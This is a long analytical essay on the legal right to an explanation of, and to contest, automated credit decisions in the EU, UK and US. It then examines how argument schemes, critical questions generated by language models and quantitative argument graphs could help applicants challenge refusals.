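Companies can still object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, but they must then give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled out such blanket exclusions.

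### A pyrrhic victory?

A month after the ruling, Metikoš called it a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions (*Dun & Bradstreet*, 2025). Metikoš explains why in more detail in a later column, *A Procedural Sedative* (2025).

The most serious problem is that companies write the explanations. A company that has made a mistake has an incentive to hide it, and the people it has refused can't check its explanation without the technical details. Even an honest company may struggle to explain a decision accurately, because different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same opaque model. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. People may then feel that the company has treated them fairly when they have learned nothing they could use to contest its decision.

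Metikoš also expects companies to use trade secrets to cause delay, since the authorities that have to weigh the interests are already overworked. This is plausible given CK's case, in which more than five years passed between the Austrian court's ruling in her favor and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

In the blog post *Right to explanation*, Radtke, a legal scholar in Munich, reads the judgment more favorably. Radtke argues that it ended the debate about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, and that counterfactuals or limited access to the decision tool can make a black box clearer to the people affected by its decisions. If someone needs the algorithm to assess what the company has told her, a national court can consider whether the company must disclose it, perhaps by examining the algorithm without showing it to her.

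Metikoš overstates the law on accuracy. A company that sends a false explanation hasn't explained the procedure it "actually applied", so it has broken the rule. The judges also held that a formula alone doesn't count as an explanation, but they didn't forbid companies from disclosing one. Metikoš is right about the practical problem, though. The Vienna court had asked whether people must be able to verify what they are told, and the CJEU didn't grant CK the list of other people's scores that the expert thought she needed. She may therefore have to go to court to find out whether the explanation she got is true, as the law requires.

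### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to explanation. When an organization uses the output of a "high-risk" AI system to make a decision about someone, she can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants.

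Article 86 differs from the GDPR mainly in that a human may have made the decision. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after considering a model's score along with other evidence, Article 86 can still entitle her to an explanation. But it doesn't let her demand a review or contest the outcome. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which Radtke thinks limits its scope because the GDPR now requires an explanation of most AI decisions. After SCHUFA, even a score that a human merely follows can count as an automated decision. Article 86 should matter most when a human really decides and the AI system is one of several influences.

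Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it is less clear when people can start using this right. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the AI Act's other rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date stayed the same.

However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For uses such as credit scoring, they now apply from December 2, 2027, so there is probably little for Article 86 to apply to until then. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system in service before the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, a private bank could still be using an exempt model in 2029, and a borrower it refused would have no claim under Article 86. Systems for public authorities must comply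 by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its article on automated decisions, Article 22, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general prohibition to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new articles took effect on February 5, 2026, and don't cover decisions made before that date.

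A British lender no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for a contract or get the applicant's explicit consent. It can often rely on its own legitimate interests, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble the EU's, but Parliament put the duty to inform people alongside the right to contest, while the EU spreads the two across different articles and a recital.

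How much information she should get is a separate question. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The consultation closed on May 29. The ICO also has to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet* when interpreting the new articles, but don't have to follow it.

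### The United States

American borrowers have had a right to reasons for much longer, but it doesn't include a right to contest the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender can meet this duty with the short list of reasons described earlier, and the Act doesn't require it to consider her reply.

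She does have a right to challenge the records behind a decision. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy, and she can dispute any errors in it. The credit bureau then usually has 30 days to investigate. Correcting the report doesn't reverse the refusal, so she may have to apply again. The lender must also tell her that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give her the reasons for it. SCHUFA made a similar argument in Europe and lost.

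In the US, the Constitution also forbids government bodies from depriving people of property, which can include a public job, without due process. Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test scores. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low rating. SAS kept its method secret, and teachers had no way to check their scores.

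In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. He observed that mistakes in the data or the code could make a score wrong. The scores also depended on one another, so a teacher who saw only her own data couldn't tell whether her score was correct. The district wouldn't promptly fix an error in one teacher's score because recalculating it could change everyone else's. The district settled before trial, agreeing not to use the scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable.

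The Houston judge and the CJEU disagreed about what a challenger needs. The CJEU required an explanation simple enough for CK to understand, so a formula was not enough. The Houston judge wanted teachers to be able to verify their scores, which they could not have done with a simple summary. He also differed on trade secrets. SAS could keep its secrets, but if fair procedure was impossible without disclosing them, the district would have to stop using the scores for dismissals. Metikoš takes a similar position, arguing that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to explain reliably.

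### Can people contest a decision without an explanation?

When the GDPR was new, many scholars doubted that it required companies to explain individual decisions. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it did not, because lawmakers mentioned such an explanation only in a non-binding recital. The binding text of Article 22(3) lists human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest. On this reading, people can challenge a decision but have no right to learn the reasons for it first.

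A procedure for contesting a decision can be enough without an explanation when the person already knows what is wrong. Someone who finds a purchase she never made on her credit card bill can dispute it without knowing how the bank processed it. Radtke suggests another reason an explanation might matter less. In most cases, a person who contests an automated decision under the GDPR is entitled to a new decision from a human. If the human starts afresh, mistakes in the model's reasoning no longer affect the person contesting.

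A fresh decision won't help the applicant who took parental leave if the loan officer uses the same definition of continuous employment. She would have to persuade the officer that her leave shouldn't count as a break, and without an explanation she might not know to mention it. In a court case she could look up the law, but a bank doesn't publish its lending rules, so she depends on the explanation to learn which rule counted against her.

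Emre Bayamlıoğlu reached a similar conclusion in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022). He treats Article 22 as a guarantee of due process and derives the duty of transparency from the right to contest. On this approach, a company should disclose what a person would need to challenge a decision, which may include more than an explanation of the model. The CJEU has since adopted the first part of this reasoning by making contestation the main purpose of the explanation.

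In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban focus on the procedure and argue that the US should also have a right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process. They describe four archetypes it could follow. The archetypes differ in whether lawmakers write precise rules or leave broad standards for others to fill in, and in whether they provide only a procedure or also say what people are entitled to.

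The GDPR right to contest is a broad, mostly procedural standard. The US system for removing copyrighted material from websites is also mainly procedural, but its rules are precise. The right to be forgotten gives people a substantive claim to have search results about them removed, subject to a broad balancing of interests. US law on credit card billing combines precise rules with substantive rights. It lists what counts as an error, and a cardholder has 60 days to report one in writing. The bank then has to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

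These differences affect how much an explanation has to tell the applicant. If a statute prohibited lenders from counting parental leave as a career break, she could win by showing that the bank had counted hers. A statement that her career break led to the refusal might be all the explanation she needed. Under the GDPR, she also has to work out why the bank's rule is wrong and persuade the bank, so she needs to know much more about the rule.

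A good explanation is of little use to a bank customer if the bank can ignore her reply. Mike (2026) concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for contestation under Article 22(3) but insufficient without institutional safeguards, including genuine human oversight and rights to challenge.

### Does the GDPR already require stronger evidence?

Freiesleben and colleagues think people already have legal rights to better evidence than the usual explanations provide. They read the right to express a view as a right to submit information the model didn't use, such as the employer's letter. They argue that the right to an explanation can cover any evidence that helps someone understand the decision, including the chance to test other inputs and see whether equally good models give different results for her. They also cite a recital under which companies should correct inaccurate data and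 minimize errors.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment firmly supports the applicant's right to see her own data. She can also send in the letter, although the GDPR doesn't specify how much weight the bank must give it. The judgment's support for letting her test different inputs is weaker, because the CJEU approved of telling people how a change in their data would have changed the result but didn't say that they could choose the change.

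Disagreement between models is the hardest to fit into the judgment. The bank has to explain the procedure it "actually applied", and it applied only one model, so the ninety-nine others it might have trained were never part of that procedure. The applicant could argue that the arbitrary choice of one model was part of the procedure, but the CJEU hasn't considered that argument. A recital about minimizing errors can support her interpretation, but it can't create a separate right to see the other models' outputs.

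Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that all this could be expensive for companies and might expose proprietary information. They reply that if a company can't give people what they need to contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate those decisions at all.

### What the explanation has to contain

The case of the applicant who took parental leave shows how the laws' requirements differ. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which her lender is a public body and the refusal deprives her of something the US Constitution protects.

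| Law | Required content | What she might receive |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Which of her data the lender used, and the procedure and principles it applied to them | "We count only unbroken work as continuous employment, and your record shows a break" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Our officer refused the loan mainly because the system flagged your employment history" |
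| UK GDPR | Information about the decision | Depends on how regulators and courts interpret the duty |
| US credit law | The specific principal reasons | "Length of employment" |
| US due process, on the Houston judge's approach | Enough to check that the result is correct | The data and the rule, so that she can work out the result herself |

Under the GDPR, the words "career break" alone shouldn't be enough of an explanation, because they leave out the bank's rule. The bank could state that rule in one short, clear sentence.

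A bank that doesn't want to reveal its rule might instead tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without the career break. This kind of counterfactual explanation fits the CJEU's suggestion for CK, but the judges wrote only that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient. The applicant can therefore argue that it isn't sufficient in her case, because it doesn't identify the rule she has to contest.

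## Argument schemes and the questions that test them

Once a bank has told an applicant which rule counted against her, she still has to find something wrong with it, and argument schemes can help. A scheme is a template for a common kind of argument, such as an appeal to an expert. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno described about 60 of them in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008). Each scheme has premises, a conclusion and a set of critical questions, each about one way the argument can fail.

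Arguments of this sort usually support their conclusions only provisionally. A career break gives a bank some reason to doubt that an applicant has a steady income, but that reason disappears if her employer kept paying her. Philosophers call such arguments defeasible, and critical questions are a way to look for information that would defeat them.

### A credit score as expert opinion

When a bank refuses someone because of a credit bureau's score, it is relying on an outside expert. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, set out the scheme for this kind of argument:

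- Major premise: Source E is an expert in a subject, S, and the claim A belongs to that subject.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: It is plausible that A is true.

Suppose a bureau gives an applicant a score of 580 and the bank requires at least 620. E is the bureau, S is credit risk, and A is the claim that she is too likely to miss payments. Each of the scheme's six critical questions raises a point she can challenge.

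| Critical question | What the applicant could attack |
|---|---|
| How credible is E as an expert source? | The bureau's record of predicting who repays |
| Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | The bank's use of a score designed for credit cards to judge a mortgage |
| Does E's testimony imply A? | The step from "580" to "too risky", if four in five people with that score repay |
| Is E reliable? | The bureau's care with its files, if it often mixes up people with similar names |
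| Is A consistent with the testimony of other experts? | The bureau's assessment, if a rival bureau scored her at 690 |
| Is A supported by evidence? | The entries behind the score, such as a missed payment that wasn't hers |

The third question is easy to overlook because it concerns the bank's reasoning rather than the bureau's. The bureau may have said only that one in five people with her score misses a payment, and the bank decided this was too many. Huang and Grote worried that people who could test a model might not think of the right query, and a standard list of questions partly solves that problem. But the applicant can do little with the third question unless someone tells her what 580 means, or with the last unless she can see her file.

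### Three ways to attack a refusal

The applicant who took parental leave can attack the bank's argument in three ways. First, she can deny a premise, which researchers call undermining. For example, she might say that she never had a career break and the bank has confused her with someone else.

She can also rebut the argument by giving reasons for the opposite conclusion. If her savings are larger than the loan, she can argue that she is a safe borrower whatever her employment history. This does not refute the bank's argument about her career break, so someone has to weigh the two arguments against each other.

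Finally, she can undercut the argument by accepting the premise but denying that it supports the conclusion in her case. She did have a break, but it was parental leave and her contract continued, so the break doesn't show that her employment was interrupted. This removes the bank's reason for thinking that she won't repay, though it doesn't prove that she will.

A notice that gives "career break" as the reason for a refusal lets the applicant undermine the argument, because she can check whether she had one. She can attempt a rebuttal even without an explanation. Undercutting is much harder because the notice omits the reasoning that connects the break to the refusal.

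The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called that step the warrant. *Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) repeats his example of Harry, who was born in Bermuda and is therefore presumably British. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda were British citizens under the law of the time. Someone who knows the warrant can look for an exception, such as Harry having given up his nationality. A list of important features gives the applicant facts like Harry's birthplace, but she has to work out the warrant herself.

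### Who has to answer

A bank that gives an argument of a recognized kind creates a presumption in favor of its conclusion. On the standard account, as Godden and Walton (2007) describe it, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to anyone who objects. The applicant can respond with a critical question, and Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of what happens next. Under one, the bank's argument fails unless the bank answers, while under the other, the question counts only if the applicant backs it up with evidence.

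Their own model, Carneades, allows for both. It is a mathematical model of argument, also available as a computer program. It turns critical questions into additional premises of three types, and a premise's type determines who has to support it. The examples show one way to set up a lender's argument.

| Type of premise | Who has to support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The bank, from the start | The bureau gave the applicant a score of 580 |
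| Assumption | The bank, but only after she questions it | The score predicts repayment for people who have taken parental leave |
| Exception | The applicant, who must bring evidence that it applies | The bureau mixed up her file with someone else's |

Gordon and colleagues use Dutch civil law to show why ordinary premises are needed. A plaintiff who claims to have a contract with the defendant must give evidence of an offer and an acceptance even if the defendant says nothing. Once the plaintiff has produced witnesses, the court must accept any factual claims that the defendant still doesn't question.

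The type of premise can determine whether an explanation is useful to the person who receives it. Suppose the bank writes, "We refused your application because people with a score of 580 repay too rarely." The applicant asks whether that is true of people whose scores fell while they were on parental leave. If the bank's claim about them is an assumption, the bank has to check its records. It may find that 90 out of 100 such borrowers repaid, which would give her a strong ground for contesting the refusal. If it has no figures, it can't rely on the premise. But if she has to prove an exception, she needs those figures herself, and only the bank and the bureau have them, so the same explanation is almost impossible to contest.

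Making the bank prove everything would be unreasonable, because an applicant could then delay any refusal by copying out all six questions. Gordon and colleagues mention a principle from civil procedure that the burden of proof may go to whoever has better access to the evidence. Under this principle, the bank would have to answer questions about how well the score works, while the applicant would have to show that she was on parental leave. US law on credit card billing already puts much of the work on the bank.

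The bank's figures may still leave the answer unclear. If the bank finds only ten similar borrowers, of whom seven repaid, neither side has proved much. Lawyers therefore distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to bring evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

A model's rules can determine who bears the burden of proof, even if no one has discussed it. If Leofante and colleagues' small loan model treats whatever its rules can't establish as false, the applicant has to establish that she was continuously employed. Undercutting the bank's reason for doubting this won't get her the loan. On the same evidence, she would get the loan under a model that approved every employed applicant unless the bank could show that their employment had been interrupted.

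### Can language models write the questions?

Few loan applicants have seen a list of argument schemes, so it would help if a language model could suggest questions for them to ask. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to build systems that suggest such questions for political and moral debates.

The competition used a dataset that Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*. It contains 220 passages of real argument, averaging about 22 questions each. Some questions came from filling in Walton's templates and others from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers labeled almost 5,000 of them as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A question was useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage. In one passage, a speaker says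 that money didn't flow into industry because capitalism in the developed world wasn't generating "sufficient surpluses". Asking how to define and measure a sufficient surplus is useful, while asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid.

Thirteen teams submitted systems, which had to write three questions for each of 34 test passages. A program compared each question with the labeled ones and gave it the label of its closest match. If nothing was close enough, the organizers judged the question, but only for each team's best submission. The final score was the percentage of useful questions.

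The system described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) won with 69 useful questions out of 102 (67.6%). The runner-up had 64, and the organizers' two baseline systems had 54 and 45. The scoring program alone had credited the winners with only 51, because many of their good questions didn't resemble any of the reference questions.

The winning system used one model to write eight questions and another to choose three. In tests with smaller models, Favero and colleagues found that choosing was the weaker step. When three questions were picked at random, 55.9% were useful, compared with 59.3% when the model chose. A perfect choice from the same candidates would have reached 93.5%. Models also judged questions poorly when Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked them to label questions directly. The models' agreement with people never exceeded 0.1 on a scale where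 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Usefulness is partly a matter of opinion, since the human annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.54.

It isn't clear how much the schemes helped. Three of the four best teams used them, but two other teams tried them and decided the gains were too small. Favero and colleagues found that 57.7% of questions were useful without schemes and 56.5% with them, but 62.4% were useful when the second model chose from both sets. Schemes also tended to make questions more repetitive. A person contesting a decision would probably do best using schemes to check for standard weaknesses and questions written without them to find anything specific to her case.

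These results come from models such as GPT-4o, which much more capable models have since replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model could do now. The passages were also mostly political speech, which differs from a refusal letter. But some of the mistakes would matter in a loan dispute. In one short passage, Hillary Clinton didn't name the trade agreement she was discussing, and many systems made up a name. If an applicant sends the bank a question containing an invented fact, the bank can easily dismiss her.

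The best question also depends on who is asking. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) uses Favero and colleagues' two-model design in a tutor for student essays. The tutor's selection step puts relevance first, then favors questions the student can answer without outside research. That makes sense for someone revising an essay, but an applicant will often want a question that only the bank can answer.

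### Questioning a model's own reasoning

Castagna and colleagues used critical questions to make models check their own reasoning. A model first plans its answer without giving it, then considers eight questions based on Toulmin's account of argument, such as whether the premises have support and whether the conclusion follows from them. If the plan passes at least seven, the model answers. Otherwise it makes a new plan. After five attempts the pass mark drops to five, and after ten the model uses its latest plan whatever its score.

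Five models did better on a set of reasoning and mathematics problems with this method than with direct answering or ordinary step-by-step prompting. In one example, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the problem is whether bananas cost more than both. Llama 3.1 70B answered no at first, but got it right with the questions. However, the same model generates the questions and checks the answers, so a mistake it can't detect will pass, and nobody outside the model can challenge the questions or the answers.

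Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine language models 200 moral dilemmas with no clear right answer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the argument scheme that best fitted each response, usually from a list of 13, and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The tested model answered these questions, and two judge models scored whether its answers were believable, relevant and sufficient. Where possible, Henselmans and colleagues ran this process separately for the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict and the justification it gave afterwards.

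About 18% of the defenses failed on at least one criterion. The rate was 1% for GPT-5.4 and between 3% and 13% for six other models, but 51% for Llama 3.3 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude judged its own answers, and a second judge from another company also scored them. Models usually failed because they didn't give sufficient reasons, and almost never because of relevance. They tended to hedge more when they failed. They contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2% of cases.

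A low score here isn't always bad for the person asking. If a model narrows its claim in response to a good question, the challenge has partly succeeded, but this can lower the model's score. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that conceding a point is legitimate when there is someone to accept the concession. Their test measures whether a model can answer a challenge, but it doesn't measure redress, because a model can defend itself badly without its verdict changing.

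They also found that the judge assigned a model's reasoning and its justification to different schemes in 21% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Justifications appealed to consequences about twice as often as the reasoning did. A user who sees only the justification could spend her time questioning the predicted consequences when the reasoning relied on something else. Some of this difference may come from the judge, however, since a single model chose all the schemes and a borderline response could have fit more than one.

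### When the scheme is wrong or missing

People face that borderline problem too, because schemes overlap. The refusal over parental leave could be an argument from an established rule that the bank lends only to people in continuous employment. It could be an argument from classification, in which the bank puts the applicant's break in the category of interrupted employment. It could also be an argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. In that case, she could ask how hard the bank looked for evidence that she was still employed. A bank would probably rather call its argument an application of a rule, because then it would only have to discuss whether she deserves an exception.

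The applicant doesn't have to accept the bank's choice of scheme. She can ask questions from all three schemes, and if two of the questions raise the same point, the repetition does little harm. The overlap matters more when a program has to pick one scheme and allocate the burden of proof based on it. She then needs to be able to dispute the choice of scheme as well as the argument. *Evaluation of LLM Reasoning via Argument Schemes* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, 2024) proposes reducing the overlap by reconciling two existing classifications, merging some schemes into hybrids and writing new ones for ethical reasoning.

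*Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) points out that Walton's schemes cover only some of the known fallacies and don't match them one to one. An argument may therefore be bad even if its scheme is well chosen and all the critical questions have satisfactory answers.

Statistical predictions are a harder case because they don't resemble the arguments people make in conversation. A lending model, for example, may combine 200 features into an estimate that an applicant has a 42% chance of repaying. Treating the model as an expert lets the applicant ask about its track record, but not about how it used her data. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) suggest recording a model's reasoning and sorting the claims by type before testing them, with critical questions for everyday arguments and established formal methods for causal claims and proofs. They haven't yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

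An applicant may want to dispute whether the bank's stated reason for refusing her was the real one, or whether it was a good one. *I understand, but* (Zaninello, Bodlović and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an argument, which supports a claim that someone doubts, from an explanation, which accounts for something that people already accept. The applicant accepts that the bank refused her and wants to know why, but she doubts that it was right to do so. The paper lists eight challenges to explanations, including whether the stated cause really produced the result and whether another cause is more plausible. If the bank blames her career break, she can use these questions to discover that her income was the real reason. Walton's questions are better for showing that a career break is a poor reason.

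Another solution is to write a scheme for the domain, as Dejl and colleagues do for clinical decisions in their ArgEval system. A scheme for lending might have three premises:

1. The applicant's record shows certain features.
2. People with those features repay too rarely to meet the bank's threshold.
3. Nothing else about the applicant sets her apart from those people.

The argument's conclusion is that the bank should refuse the applicant's loan. Its critical questions could cover most of the grounds that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. Is the record correct? Do equally good models agree about the applicant? Does she have evidence that the model didn't consider, such as a letter from her employer? Another question could be whether the bank is allowed to use all of those features. The bank would have to answer the question about other models because only it can train them, and the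 applicant would have to supply the letter.

This scheme sets out the bank's case for relying on the model, however the model calculates its results, so she could use it even against a neural network that nobody can interpret. It wouldn't tell her which feature had mattered most, though. She would also need to know who wrote the scheme, because a bank that drafts its own can leave out the question about other models, just as it can choose to send her a harmless counterfactual.

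## Argument graphs that recompute the verdict

An applicant who has found the weak point in a refusal still needs the bank's system to respond to it. An argument graph stores the reasons for and against a decision and the links between them, so a program can recalculate the decision when someone adds a reason.

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the simplest version in 1995. It contains only arguments and the attacks between them, and the task is to find which arguments can be accepted together. Suppose the bank argues that the applicant's employment wasn't continuous. She attacks this by arguing that she was on parental leave and her contract continued. Nothing attacks her argument, so it is accepted and the bank's is rejected. If the bank then shows that her contract ended during the leave, her argument is rejected and the bank's original one is accepted again.

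Dung's graphs can't always settle a dispute. "Her income covers the repayments, so grant the loan" and "Her employment wasn't continuous, so refuse it" attack each other, and either could stand without the other. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) distinguishes credulous acceptance, for arguments that belong to at least one set that can stand together, from skeptical acceptance, for arguments that belong to every such set. Here both arguments are credulously accepted, but neither is skeptically accepted. The bank still has to decide, so it needs to know how strong each argument is.

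### Calculating the loan decision

Later researchers added support links and numbers to Dung's graphs, creating the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its weight before considering the arguments for and against it. A formula then computes each argument's final strength, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports.

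One widely used formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number. If their strengths are *v₁* to *vₙ*, the combined attack is:

1 − (1 − *v₁*) × (1 − *v₂*) × … × (1 − *vₙ*)

Two attackers with strengths of 0.5 therefore combine to 0.75, and an argument without attackers has a combined attack of 0. The formula treats supporters in the same way. It then adjusts the argument's base score *b* by comparing the combined support *s* with the combined attack *a*:

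- If *s* is at least as large as *a*, the strength is *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *a*).
- If *a* is larger, the strength is *b* − *b* × (*a* − *s*).

In the loan case, "Grant the loan" starts at 0.5, and the bank lends only if its final strength is above 0.5. The attacking argument, "Her employment was not continuous", has a strength of 0.7. The supporting argument, "Her income covers the repayments", has a strength of 0.6. The final strength of "Grant the loan" is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.45, so the bank refuses.

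The applicant now adds an argument against the attacker, saying that the break was parental leave and her contract continued. If this argument scores 0.5, the attacker falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. "Grant the loan" rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.35) = 0.625, and she gets the loan.

Her reply needed a score of only about 0.15 to succeed, because the two sides were already close. If the argument about her income had scored 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same reply, scored at 0.5, would have raised "Grant the loan" from 0.3 to 0.475. The bank would have had to take her leave into account but could still have refused the loan.

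The starting score also matters because it works like a burden of proof. If "Grant the loan" had started at 0.3, her reply would have brought it to only 0.475. Even a start of 0.5 isn't quite neutral, because she loses if the two sides are equally strong.

A strength of 0.625 doesn't mean she has a 62.5% chance of repaying. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses similar graphs to record how people review AI-generated metadata, describes the strengths as "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". It also points out that the framework doesn't determine the base scores, so an assessor has to assign them.

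Someone also has to choose the formula. Quadratic energy, an alternative to DF-QuAD, adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. If the difference is *E*, the argument moves a fraction *E*² / (1 + *E*²) of the way from its base score toward 1 if *E* is positive, or toward 0 if it is negative. Suppose a loan application has one attacker at 0.8 and two supporters at 0.5. DF-QuAD combines the supporters to 0.75, which gives "Grant the loan" a strength of 0.475. Quadratic energy adds them to get 1, which gives a strength of about 0.52. The applicant would get the loan under one formula and not the other, so she has reason to ask why the bank chose the one it did.

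### Letting a language model build the graph

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a language model to write the arguments and score them. Their systems judge whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of those.
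2. The model scores each argument from 0% to 100% for how good a case it makes. The claim itself starts either at 0.5 or at the model's own confidence that it is true.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength, and the program labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model Mixtral classified it as false both when prompted directly and when prompted to reason step by step. In the argumentative version, the supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70, and the claim's final strength was 0.75, which made the verdict "true". If the claim had started at 0.5, it would have reached only 0.575. Mixtral must therefore have given it a starting score of about 0.71, which already favored "true" before the program counted any arguments.

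Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on 500 claims from each of three datasets, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They also tried a larger model, GPT-4o, on MedClaim. These are the accuracy figures for two of the OpenAI models, with one argument on each side:

| Dataset and model | Direct question | Chain of thought | Confidence score alone | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model sets the start |
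|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain of thought. That conclusion is fair for the last column, but in these rows the method scores 5 to 11 points lower than chain of thought when the claim starts at 0.5.

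The difference between the last two columns matters for anyone who wants to contest a verdict. Asking the model only for its confidence in the claim works almost as well as adding arguments to that confidence, so most of the accuracy in the last column seems to come from the starting score. The graph contains no reason for that score, so a user who disagrees with Mixtral's 0.71 has no argument behind it to attack.

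Starting the claim at 0.5 removes this problem, but the formula may then add little. With one argument on each side, the verdict depends only on which argument the model scored higher. Much better models have since replaced the ones in the table and may write and score arguments better, but the verdict would still depend only on that comparison, whatever the model.

### Faithful to the calculation

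Researchers often say, with good reason, that these graphs are faithful explanations by construction. The program calculates the verdict from the graph, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. If a bank really decides loans this way, the graph it shows a rejected applicant is the one that produced the decision.

But this covers only the third step. A language model supplied the arguments and scores in the first two, and the graph doesn't show why the model wrote one attacker rather than another or scored it 0.7 rather than 0.4. Asking the model for its reasons would give the user no more assurance of a faithful answer than a chain of thought does.

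The scores can depend heavily on how the system obtains them. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared asking a model for a score with three methods that estimate its confidence from repeated answers. Asking directly was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 configurations. In one of them, Gemma 2 judged 66% of StrategyClaim claims correctly with direct scores and 46%, which is below chance, with the worst alternative. All the verdicts, including the wrong ones, were faithful to their graphs. The study used small models and ran each configuration once, so the exact figures may not hold up.

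The way a model divides up its arguments can also change the result. In the loan case, it might list "Her employment was not continuous" and "She has had a career break" as separate attackers, each scoring 0.7. Their combined score is 0.91, which lowers the strength of "Grant the loan" to 0.345. The applicant's reply about parental leave answers both, but attaching it to only one raises that strength to just 0.40, and she has to attach it to both to reach 0.51 and get the loan. She first has to notice that the bank has counted the same objection twice.

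A newer system, described in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), addresses the unexplained starting score by always starting the claim at 0.5. Its models are trained to write and score the arguments, and it can answer "uncertain" when the claim's strength is in the middle of the range. It did better than earlier argumentative systems on two datasets and was competitive with models that answer directly.

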